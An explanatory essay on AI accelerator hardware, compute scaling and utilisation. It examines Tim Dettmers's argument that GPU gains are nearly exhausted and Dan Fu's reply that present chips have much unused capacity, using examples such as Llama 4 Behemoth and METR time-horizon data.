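# Next-generation AI hardware and the future of AI progress: how far better chips can take AI, and where compute and power efficiency reach their limits

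## How computing hardware shapes what AI can do

Modern AI systems are very large mathematical functions. Creating one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and running it for millions of users takes a good deal more. Specialised chips do that arithmetic, and their speed, price and electricity use limit how large a system a developer can build and affect what each answer costs.

The research group Epoch AI, in *AI scaling* (2026), finds that training AI systems with more computation, power and data has consistently improved their performance. The returns diminish, though. According to a 2023 article in Asterisk magazine, OpenAI found in 2020 that ten times the computation lowers a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 11%. Each further 11% reduction needs another tenfold increase, so people argue about how fast computing grows as well as how much of it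 there is today.

### Training, inference and matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them.

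Training sets a model's weights from data. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and works backwards from the last layer to the first, adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Inference is running the trained model with its weights fixed, as when a chatbot writes a reply.

Both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. To compute the weighted sums for a whole layer, the computer multiplies a list of inputs (a vector) by a table of weights (a matrix). When it processes many inputs at once (a batch), the inputs also form a matrix. In *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

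Matrix multiplication suits fast chips because it needs little data relative to the arithmetic it involves. To multiply two square matrices with 1,000 numbers on a side, a computer reads two million numbers and does about two billion operations, or about a thousand operations per number read. Doubling the side multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four. Very few algorithms behave like this. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a textbook chapter, gives this as a large part of the reason AI developers favour designs dominated by matrix multiplication.

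The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, a model uses each of its parameters about once, in one multiplication and one addition. That takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token.

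Only the parameters active for a given token count toward the compute it needs. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which hold many alternative blocks of weights and route each token through a few of them. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion for any one token needs about 200 billion FLOP per token.

Training costs three times as much per token. For every matrix multiplication on the way forward there are two of the same size on the way back: one works out how the error depends on the weights, and the other passes the error to the layer before. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token, or, in the formula that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives for the total,

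$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. With 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, $C$ comes to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The rule leaves out part of the arithmetic in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. The omitted arithmetic per token grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model estimates that, for a large model, it exceeds the rest of the training arithmetic only when the text is longer than about 64,000 tokens. The rule therefore works well for short texts but gives too low a figure for very long ones.

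### What an accelerator contains

An accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Both join a large amount of arithmetic circuitry to a stack of fast memory.

The arithmetic circuitry of a TPU is a grid of cells, 128 by 128 in most versions. The weights stay in the cells while the inputs flow through. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to a running sum from its neighbour, and passes the new sum on. Intermediate results never travel back to memory. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (Jouppi, Young, Patil and colleagues, 2018) explains that this saves energy because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic does. An Nvidia GPU divides the same job among many separate cores. The H100,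 a common yardstick for AI computing, has 132 of them, according to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About GPUs*.

An accelerator's on-chip memory is fast but tiny, while its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips beside the accelerator, is far larger and slower. According to the programming site freeCodeCamp, the largest on-chip cache of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU holds about 126 megabytes, while its HBM holds 192 gigabytes, roughly 1,500 times as much. A large model's weights are therefore stored in HBM. To multiply two matrices, the chip copies a block of each into on-chip memory, multiplies them while fetching the next blocks, and writes the result back. If fetching takes longer than multiplying, the arithmetic units sit idle. This happens often because memory speed has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed.

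Big models do not fit on one chip. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and Google's TPU v5p has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Developers split such a model across several chips, which have to exchange partial results over direct links. Based on the figures in How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, each v5p link is about 25 times slower than the chip's own HBM. Google connects up to 8,960 v5p chips in a single network of these links.

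### How to compare chips

Energy efficiency is the number of operations a chip does per joule. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP per joule and FLOP/s per watt are the same quantity. Each processor on Nvidia's K80, a GPU card from 2014, could do at most 2.8 trillion FLOP/s and drew up to 150 watts, which is 19 billion FLOP per joule.

Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of purchase price. If a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost $25,000, it would offer 40 billion FLOP/s per dollar. This excludes the cost of electricity, so a chip can have good price-performance but poor energy efficiency, or the reverse.

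Both measures depend on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise, but it takes less memory and smaller circuits. Jouppi and colleagues report that multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of multiplying 16-bit numbers with fractional parts. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of over 180 accelerators, finds that developers have moved to lower-precision formats over time, using new hardware designed for them. Some of the headline progress in chips comes from this change, so a fair comparison uses the same format for every chip.

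Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, but that figure applies only when the matrices contain zeros in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip half the work. For ordinary matrices, the peak is about 989 trillion.

Real workloads fall short even of that. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that a workload achieves. According to How To Scale Your Model, an H100 usually reaches 80 to 85% of its peak at best. Whole training runs achieve less, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another; Asterisk put the range at 30 to 75% in 2023. With 10,000 H100s, the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run above would take about 18 days at 40% utilisation and about nine days at 80%.

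### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and the turn to specialised chips

For decades, nobody needed special chips to get faster computing because ordinary ones kept improving. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points showing how many components a chip held when the cost per component was lowest, for the years 1959 to 1964. The Computer History Museum's *1965* timeline entry recounts that he extrapolated a doubling every 12 months, to 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years, which became known as Moore's law. The law describes how many components fit on a chip and at what cost, but doesn't cover speed or power.

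In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard worked out what happens when every part of a transistor shrinks in proportion. Halving its length and width lets four transistors fit where one did. Halving the voltage and current as well cuts each transistor's power to a quarter, because power is voltage times current, so the four together draw as much power as the original one. The smaller transistors also switch about twice as fast. Ideally, the same area of silicon could therefore do eight times the work per second without getting hotter.

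Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s. Transistors kept shrinking, but designers could not keep lowering voltage and current without making chips unreliable, because at very low voltages a transistor leaks current when it should be off. At a fixed voltage, halving a transistor's dimensions only halves the energy used each time it switches, while four times as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles even if the clock runs no faster. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds, which have been flat since 2004, and began to put several processor cores on each chip.

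Extra cores help only if the work can be divided among them. According to Amdahl's law, from 1967, if one eighth of a task has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole task more than eight times faster. Ordinary software has many such sequential parts. Jouppi and colleagues show the effect on a standard benchmark for general-purpose processors, where performance grew 52% a year in the best period, 23% a year after Dennard scaling ended, and about 3% a year at the time they wrote.

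Amdahl's law does little to limit the speedup of matrix multiplication. Each entry in the product depends only on one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, so thousands of units can compute different entries at the same time. The sequence of operations is also predictable, so a chip that does little besides matrix multiplication can omit most of the circuitry that a general-purpose processor needs to determine its next operation.

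Google began work on a specialised chip for neural networks, the TPU, in 2013, after a projection that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing demands on its data centres. Its engineers designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months. Control circuitry took up 2% of the chip. On Google's own workloads, the TPU ran neural networks 15 to 30 times faster than general-purpose processors and GPUs, with 30 to 80 times the energy efficiency. The chip's builders made these measurements themselves, but they used production software and rival chips of the same generation. Part of the gain came from 8-bit arithmetic, and the TPU could do only inference. Removing unneeded circuitry is also a one-time gain, whereas Dennard scaling brought gains with each generation of transistors.

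### GPUs and AlexNet

Nvidia and its competitors originally developed GPUs to draw three-dimensional graphics for games, which, like AI, requires many simple calculations in parallel. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs to do other kinds of work.

Neural networks were then an old idea with a patchy record. According to Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, they needed much more training data and enough computing power to use it, both from outside the field. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group completed in 2009, supplied the data. In 2011 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, began training a network on ImageNet with Ilya Sutskever and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton. They used a computer with two Nvidia cards in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house.

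AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, beat its competitors in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Before it, almost none of the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks, and afterwards almost all did. A training run took five to six days, and Alex Krizhevsky, its lead developer, spent a year adjusting the network and training it again. On hardware ten times slower, each run would have taken about two months, so he could have completed only about six in a year. But GPUs were not enough by themselves. A Swiss laboratory had already used them to train a similar network, DanNet, which won four image-recognition contests in 2011, but those contests used smaller datasets and the wins did not change the field.

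### Better chips, more chips, better algorithms

The compute used to train a model equals the length of the run multiplied by the number of chips, the peak FLOP/s of each chip and the utilisation. Epoch AI finds that this compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. Individual chips have improved much more slowly.

Most of the growth in training compute came from spending. Epoch AI attributes 40 to 48% of it to the use of more chips, depending on how many of the largest models the analysis includes. Epoch AI separately estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third since 2018. Runs cannot keep getting longer, because those of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, and on current trends the largest models will reach that point around 2027. Utilisation has risen slightly at most, though only 22 models have usable figures.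 That leaves roughly a quarter of the growth for faster chips, but the estimates cover different periods and do not add up exactly.

Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Some, such as mixtures of experts, reduce the arithmetic. Others arrange the same arithmetic better. FlashAttention, for example, computes attention in small blocks so that the chip reads and writes HBM less often. It tripled the training speed of GPT-2, an early language model, though the usual gain is smaller, according to Asterisk's article. Some improvements depend on both algorithms and chips. A 4-bit format, for instance, helps only if the chip has circuits for it and the model still works with such coarse numbers.

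People who agree on most of this history disagree about what comes next, and in particular about whether hardware can carry AI as far as AGI, meaning AI able to do all or nearly all the work people can do. Their positions fall into four broad views:

- Hardware gains are almost used up: Tim Dettmers, who wrote *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues in FirstMark's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a podcast debate, that GPUs will not improve meaningfully any more.
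- Present chip designs have much further to go, because developers leave most of the capacity of current chips unused, as Dan Fu argues in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), published by Fu's employer, a seller of computing services.
- AI needs a different kind of computer, one that does not shuttle data between separate memory and arithmetic units or does not rely on conventional digital circuits at all.
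- Algorithms and spending matter more than better chips, so AI could keep advancing for some time even if chips improved slowly.

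## The view that hardware gains are almost used up

Dettmers published *Why AGI Will Not Happen* on his blog on 10 December 2025. He has researched how to run neural networks with fewer bits per number, one of the sources of progress he believes is now exhausted. He argues that people who forecast AGI treat computing power as an abstract quantity that keeps growing, and never ask what a chip has to do physically to produce an answer.

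### The argument

Dettmers's case comes down to five premises.

1. Moving data costs more than computing on it. To do useful work, a chip has to fetch information from far away and combine it with information nearby. Smaller transistors make the combining much cheaper, but according to Dettmers the cost of fetching grows with the square of the distance, so it falls more slowly. His example is a processor's caches, the small memories near its arithmetic units. All of them use the same technology, yet the larger ones are slower because they sit further away. A manufacturer could easily build a chip with a peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, he writes, but no memory could keep it supplied.
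2. Linear progress needs exponential resources. Machines and materials take up space, so they get in one another's way as more of them gather in one place. Ideas have a similar problem. Two independent ideas can multiply each other's effect, but most new ideas in a mature field refine old ones and add little. Dettmers compares AI to particle physics, where experiments cost billions of dollars and mostly rule theories out. OpenAI's 2020 finding, that each 11% cut in a language model's loss takes ten times the compute, fits this premise well.
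3. GPU price-performance peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that a designer can add only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores (circuits that multiply small matrices), HBM, hardware for moving blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, and only two more remain before each number has a single bit. Dettmers concludes from his own experiments that any further change of format will trade memory use against computing speed.
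4. Improvements to whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027. Much of the engineering at this level goes into moving the key-value cache, the stored results that save a model from reprocessing earlier text. Dettmers thinks there is essentially one best way to design such a system, so nobody can stay ahead for long.
5. Better GPUs used to cancel out the rising cost of progress. While chips improved exponentially, developers got steady progress for roughly steady increases in spending. Without that help, their costs grow exponentially.

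He concludes from these that scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He also concludes that AGI will never happen and that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people and keeps improving itself, is a fantasy.

### Which conclusions follow

If Dettmers is right about GPUs and racks, a dollar will buy no more computing next year than it does this year, so a developer who wants ten times the compute must spend ten times as much. Each step of progress also needs more compute than the last, and nobody can keep multiplying their spending, so progress from scaling must eventually slow. This part of the argument is valid, but the premise about price-performance is in dispute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that price-performance has risen 49% a year since 2023.

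Dettmers's deadline of one or two years also depends on how far spending can still rise, which he doesn't estimate. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If chips stopped improving, keeping up that pace would require five times as much money each year. The deadline therefore implies that training budgets can grow no more than 5- to 25-fold. That may be right, but it depends on electricity, chip supply and the patience of investors, not on the physics of GPUs.

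Epoch AI's figures are also evidence against the claim that better GPUs used to cancel out the rising cost. Training costs have been growing exponentially all along, by a factor of 3.5 a year. Training compute has grown 5-fold a year, so each year a dollar of training has bought roughly 1.4 times as much compute as the year before.

Suppose developers can afford training runs up to 100 times as expensive as today's. If price-performance kept improving at the old rate, they would reach that limit in about three years and eight months, with some 370 times today's compute. If it stopped improving, they would reach the limit ten months sooner, with only 100 times today's compute. Under these assumptions, the end of hardware progress would leave developers with nearly three quarters less compute, but scaling would still continue for almost three years.

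The conclusion that slower progress rules out AGI also depends on progress stopping before AGI is reached. Dettmers does not estimate how much compute AGI would take. He relies instead on defining AGI as able to do everything people can do, including physical work, which he calls the largest part of the economy. He argues that robots learn according to scaling laws much like those of language models, but that collecting data in the physical world costs too much. He adds that factories already have specialised robots, and that most unsolved problems in robotics, such as stitching sleeves onto T-shirts, are not worth solving.

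Anyone who defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all the work people do at a computer could accept all of this and still expect AGI soon. Whether a job is worth automating helps predict which robots people will buy, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could do the job.

The claim about robot data also looks weaker than it did in 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that its general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 can control physical robots on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do. On a benchmark with a simulated two-arm robot, it outperformed most AI systems built specifically for robots. The tasks Anthropic demonstrated, which included solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap, are much simpler than plumbing or nursing, but they suggest that some of the skill needed to control a robot can come from data unrelated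 to robots.

The case against superintelligence rests on diminishing returns. A system that improves itself needs resources like any other, so each improvement is harder than the last. Dettmers expects such a system to fill gaps in what AI can do without extending the frontier. This is a reasonable objection to a runaway process in which each improvement makes the next one easier, but AI could still slowly surpass human ability without contradicting any of the five premises.

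### The comparison with brains

Dettmers supports the idea of a hard limit with an analogy from biology. An animal's diet limits how many neurons it can feed, and he says one can calculate a primate's neuron count from its calorie intake with 99% accuracy. Cooking raised the limit for humans by making food easier to digest. But a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and he argues that if human brains were any bigger, her gut could not extract enough energy for both. He believes digital computers are close to a similar limit.

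The analogy is flawed because a data centre can draw far more power than an animal. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI. A gigawatt would power about 50 million brains, so energy alone would stop such a data centre from matching one brain only if silicon were more than 50 million times less efficient than neurons.

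Dettmers had made a better version of the argument in August 2020, in a discussion on the LessWrong forum titled *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*. He wrote that the brain's main advantage is how densely it packs its computing. Silicon built that densely would overheat, so builders have to spread the work over many chips, which then lose time communicating.

Another commenter in the thread replied that a computer could be as large as the moon before the speed of light made its signals slower than a brain's. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and in that time light travels 1,500 kilometres, roughly the radius of the moon. This argument doesn't address bandwidth, the amount of data that the connections can carry. For that the commenter pointed to stacked memory, optical links and packages that join several small chips. Engineers can improve all of these,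 so the limit on a group of chips moves over time, unlike the limit on a pregnant woman's diet.

### Is the transformer close to optimal?

The transformer is the design behind nearly all large language models. It alternates between attention, which gathers information from distant tokens, and blocks of ordinary neurons that process the result for each token. Dettmers argues that useful information processing always needs both steps and that the transformer does each in about the simplest way. He concludes that it is "close to physically optimal" and that research on new designs can therefore add little.

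Simplicity is a poor measure of efficiency, however. He gives no lower bound on the energy or data movement that a given level of performance requires, and without one he cannot show that the transformer is near an optimum.

A stronger objection is that a model's abilities depend on its training as well as its design. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are mostly transformers too. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. So even if Dettmers is right about the architecture, better training can still produce large gains.

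### The forecast of 2020

In his comment in the 2020 thread, Dettmers, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, also wrote that AGI would be physically impossible with classical computers, a view he had held for five years. Nobody can build structures smaller than atoms, a given area of chip can shed only so much heat, manufacturing errors multiply as structures shrink, and signals cannot travel faster than light. He expected the industry to hit all these limits "within a couple of years", after which models would not improve much further. He thought two orders of magnitude of additional capability were realistic, plus one or two more from networks designed to scale better, such as mixtures of experts. He saw no way around the limits except quantum computers, which he thought might arrive between 2035 and 2037.

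A couple of years from August 2020 is 2022. According to Epoch AI's figures, the compute behind the leading language models had grown about 10,000-fold by late 2026. That is four orders of magnitude, the top of Dettmers's range if "capability" means compute. But the growth has not stopped, and his prediction that models would barely improve was wrong. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, could write fluent paragraphs, while the best models of 2026 can complete software projects that take a skilled person more than a day.

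The limits on his list mostly apply to single chips. He recognised that developers could use more chips, but he expected networking to cap the size of a cluster, so that adding chips beyond that point would make it slower. The cap has turned out to be much higher than he thought, and using more chips accounts for a large part of the growth in compute since then. Like the older forecast, *Why AGI Will Not Happen* gives reasons why individual chips are reaching their limits, then sets a deadline for the whole field a year or two away. The earlier miss is a good reason to distrust the new deadline, but it is weaker evidence against the limits themselves, since a forecaster can be right about a limit and far too early about when it will matter.

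Dettmers's 2020 forecast also depended on his definition of AGI. He required a system that makes no "silly" mistakes, which led to a substantially different forecast, according to *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, a review of the discussion. Dettmers wrote that he would largely agree with Ethan Perez, another participant, if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average. Perez gave a 25% chance that developers would reach AGI by scaling and combining existing techniques, with 2029 as the median date if they did.

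### The forecast of 2025, one year on

Dettmers's "one, maybe two more years" end in December 2026 or December 2027. He also suggested in late 2025 that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, with no meaningful improvement in AI afterward. There is now a year of measurements to compare with that suggestion.

METR, an independent research organisation, measures AI systems by their time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this predicted chance is 50%.

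Nine days after Dettmers published his essay, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results. The model's time horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's episode *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. In METR's original plot, the horizon doubled every four months, or grew eightfold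 in a year. The long-run trend in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is a doubling every 196 days, or less than fourfold growth in a year.

The time horizons of individual models are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3.

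A bigger worry is that the tasks suit AI. Most come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can usually check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures but notes that these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful, although ratings rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for the newest models.

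Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside AI companies give a truer picture than benchmarks. He finds that the length of real tasks that AI can do reliably at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a serious objection to the steepest forecasts, but AI's abilities were still growing rather than levelling off. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%.

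Epoch AI's index has not flattened either. Its score has risen by the same amount each year while training compute has grown fivefold a year, which is consistent with one of Dettmers's premises. METR's horizon has grown exponentially over the same period, so whether AI progress counts as linear depends partly on the measure.

Continued progress in AI does not prove that hardware is still improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. Dettmers could therefore still be right about GPUs. The finding fits less well with his view that a mature field has only small refinements left and that the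 transformer leaves little room for better software. If that were so, research should have yielded less in 2026 than before.

The second year of his forecast ends in December 2027. If the index flattens by then while training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, scaling will have run out much as he predicted. If training compute stops growing for lack of money or electricity while chips keep improving, AI progress may slow on his schedule, but for a different reason. Another year of gains at the present rate would prove his deadline wrong but would not settle his claim about GPUs, which only measurements of the chips can test.

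## The view that present chip designs have much further to go

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers in December 2025 with an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen – A Computational Perspective*. Fu is an assistant professor at UC San Diego and leads the team at Together AI that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out each step of a model's arithmetic on a GPU. Together AI sells computing services, so it benefits when customers believe that good software can get much more out of a chip.

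Fu's argument could succeed even if GPUs stopped improving tomorrow. According to Together AI's summary, he sees three sources of room:

- Developers leave most of their chips' capacity unused. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20% of peak FLOP/s, and inference often stays in single digits.
- Current models are a "lagging indicator" of hardware, because developers trained them on older chips. When Fu wrote, clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had barely begun to affect the models people could use.
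- Engineers can recover much of the unused capacity by designing software and hardware together, and can go further by training with 4-bit numbers.

Better software mostly works by raising utilisation, so adding the gains from both would largely count the same improvement twice. Fu shows that developers could get more compute from their chips, but the summary gives no estimate of how much compute AGI would take. The argument relies instead on the usefulness of present models, which can already help people write fast GPU kernels.

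### What utilisation measures

Fu's 20% refers to model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, which counts only the arithmetic that the model's mathematics requires. For training,

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{6Pr}{nF},$$

where $P$ is the number of active parameters, $r$ the number of tokens the cluster processes per second, $n$ the number of chips and $F$ the peak FLOP/s of each.

NVIDIA (2026) lists hardware FLOP utilisation, or HFU, as another key measure of training efficiency. HFU also counts arithmetic that the chips repeat. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. If a run repeats the whole forward pass, its chips do eight FLOP per parameter per token instead of six, so an MFU of 40% corresponds to an HFU of 53%, even though the model learns no faster.

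*Day 1｜GPU 很忙？* (黃, 2026), a Chinese-language tutorial, explains that the percentage on a GPU's monitoring screen is the share of time in which at least one kernel was running. A GPU can therefore show 100% for a whole minute without processing any tokens. When many GPUs spend their time exchanging data, the screen often shows nearly 100% while only 10 to 20% of their cores are active.

TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* covers a report on a different quantity. The software company Cast AI found that average GPU utilisation was 5% across tens of thousands of business computing clusters. The main cause was that companies reserve far more chips than they need, which better kernels would not fix.

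### A worked example: Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025. It is a mixture of experts with 288 billion active parameters out of about two trillion. In a passage that Nesov, a frequent commenter on AI hardware at LessWrong, quotes from the announcement, Meta reported 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU while training in 8-bit numbers on 32,000 GPUs. Nesov takes these to be H100s. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so its peak for ordinary matrices is about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s:

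$$\frac{390}{1{,}979} \approx 20\%.$$

This matches Fu's figure. With more than 30 trillion tokens of training data, the run needed at least 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have taken 48 days at the reported speed. At 40% utilisation, it would have taken 24 days.

Nesov points out that Meta had reached about 40% with Llama 3 405B, an earlier model that uses all its parameters for every token. He attributes the drop to mixture-of-experts models being harder to train. These models send each token to experts that may be on different chips, which then have to wait for the data to arrive.

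But the comparison mixes two number formats. Llama 3's utilisation was 38 to 43% of the 16-bit peak, according to 黃, or roughly 375 to 425 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Behemoth's 390 trillion falls inside that range, so Meta's GPUs were doing about as much arithmetic per second as before. Utilisation halved because the 8-bit peak is twice as high. The switch to 8 bits should have made the GPUs faster, but the extra communication probably cancelled the gain, and some steps may have stayed in 16 bits, as they usually do in 8-bit training.

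Accepting low utilisation can also produce a better model. Nesov estimates that a mixture of experts with Behemoth's proportions gets about three times as much out of each operation as a conventional model, which uses all its parameters. On that estimate, a conventional model trained at twice the utilisation would still have learned less in the same time. Developers care about the quality of the model more than utilisation itself, so the gap between 20% and 100% utilisation overstates what they could gain.

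### What other developers achieve

Higher utilization is possible. 黃 gives about 46% for PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, and 55.2% for MegaScale, a ByteDance training system, and puts the ceiling for pure matrix multiplication at 70 to 80%. Huxiu's *都在说缺算力，90% 的AI芯片却被「浪费」了？* (2026) puts the best teams at 60 to 70% but doesn't name the runs. A target of 40% therefore looks reasonable and 60% ambitious, though high utilization is harder to reach with a large mixture-of-experts model in 8-bit numbers than it was with PaLM.

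More recent figures come second-hand from benchmark.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy. Wąskie gardła hamują rozwój*, a Polish article based on reporting by The Information. It gives about 11% of peak for xAI and 40 to 46% for companies such as Meta and Google. At 11%, xAI's 500,000 to 550,000 chips would do as much computing as 55,000 to 60,000 running at their peak. The number format alone could explain why Meta's figure is higher than Behemoth's 20%, since Behemoth's 390 trillion FLOP/s is 39% of an H100's 16-bit peak.

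The article gives several reasons for low utilisation. Training comes in bursts, and clusters sit idle while researchers study the results and decide what to do next. Memory can't supply data as fast as the chips can process it. Thousands of chips have to stay in step, so a small delay in one place slows them all. Some researchers make their GPUs look busy so that another team won't get them. If xAI's 11% includes idle time between runs, better scheduling would fix much of the problem, and utilisation during a single xAI training run may be far higher than 11%.

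Estimates of how long GPUs wait for data vary widely. Huxiu reports that they spend 30 to 65% of training time waiting for data from storage. In City AM's *Half of AI's most expensive chips are sitting idle, says tech expert*, Jürgen Hatheier of Ciena says GPUs spend half their time waiting for data. Ciena makes network equipment, so it profits from that diagnosis. Even if Hatheier is right, a perfect network would only double the speed.

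### Inference

The single-digit figures for inference are a weaker sign of room for improvement. To generate a token, a chip must read every active weight from memory, and it does little arithmetic with each one. Serving many users in one batch helps, because the chip can then use each weight for all of them. But every conversation needs its own key-value cache in HBM, so memory limits the batch size.

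Nesov argues that this held back Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Most Hopper systems joined only eight chips in their fastest network, whereas a Blackwell rack joins 72 and can hold many more caches. In his view, Blackwell fixed a mistake in the earlier design, so later systems can't repeat the gain. A commenter in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* objected that DeepSeek generates text with V3 on groups of at least 320 GPUs spread over 40 servers. This supports Fu's view, because it suggests that software can get around part of the limit on older hardware.

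Dettmers points out that such large groups are efficient only when they have enough users to fill them. He too sees room for improvement, since he believes better software could let a much smaller operator run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI runs its own. For the largest deployments, however, he calls efficient inference "largely a solved engineering problem" and says engineers can bring it close to the physical optimum.

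That is compatible with single-digit utilisation, because a chip may be reading from memory as fast as it can while its arithmetic units sit idle. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them*, for example, describes how the company used AI agents to rewrite the kernels for a model with a billion parameters, raising its speed on a Blackwell GPU from 1,649 to 2,118 tokens per second. The company measured this 28% gain itself, against hand-written kernels. At two FLOP per parameter per token, the new speed is about 4 trillion FLOP/s, which is less than half a percent of even an H100's 16-bit peak, but this doesn't mean that software could make the model 200 times faster.

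### Fitting models to chips

Developers can also change the model to suit the chip. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded the research firm, says that DeepSeek shaped its experts to suit Hopper GPUs, and that this is why Google's TPUs struggle to run its models. In *SemiAnalysis创始人*, a Chinese report on the interview, 龙 writes that Patel claims improving the model, the kernels and the chip separately might give an eightfold gain, while improving them together can give a 100-fold gain.

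A training run at 20% utilisation can become at most five times faster on the same chips in the same number format. Most of a hundredfold gain would therefore have to come from models that need less arithmetic or from new chips. Patel attributes a roughly 30-fold gain from Hopper to Blackwell, in the best deployments, mainly to hardware, but says that most of the overall improvement in the past three years came from models. His hundredfold figure is a round number from an interview, and it covers much more than unused capacity.

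Fitting a model closely to one chip also has a drawback, because engineers have to redo much of the work when the next chip arrives. Utilisation may rise in every generation as they learn to use the new hardware, but part of each rise only recovers what was lost in switching chips.

### The lag between chips and models

Behemoth also illustrates Fu's point about lag. Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, and Meta was still training on it three years later. Nesov thought that by then Meta should have had at least 100,000 H100s available for the run, three times as many as it used.

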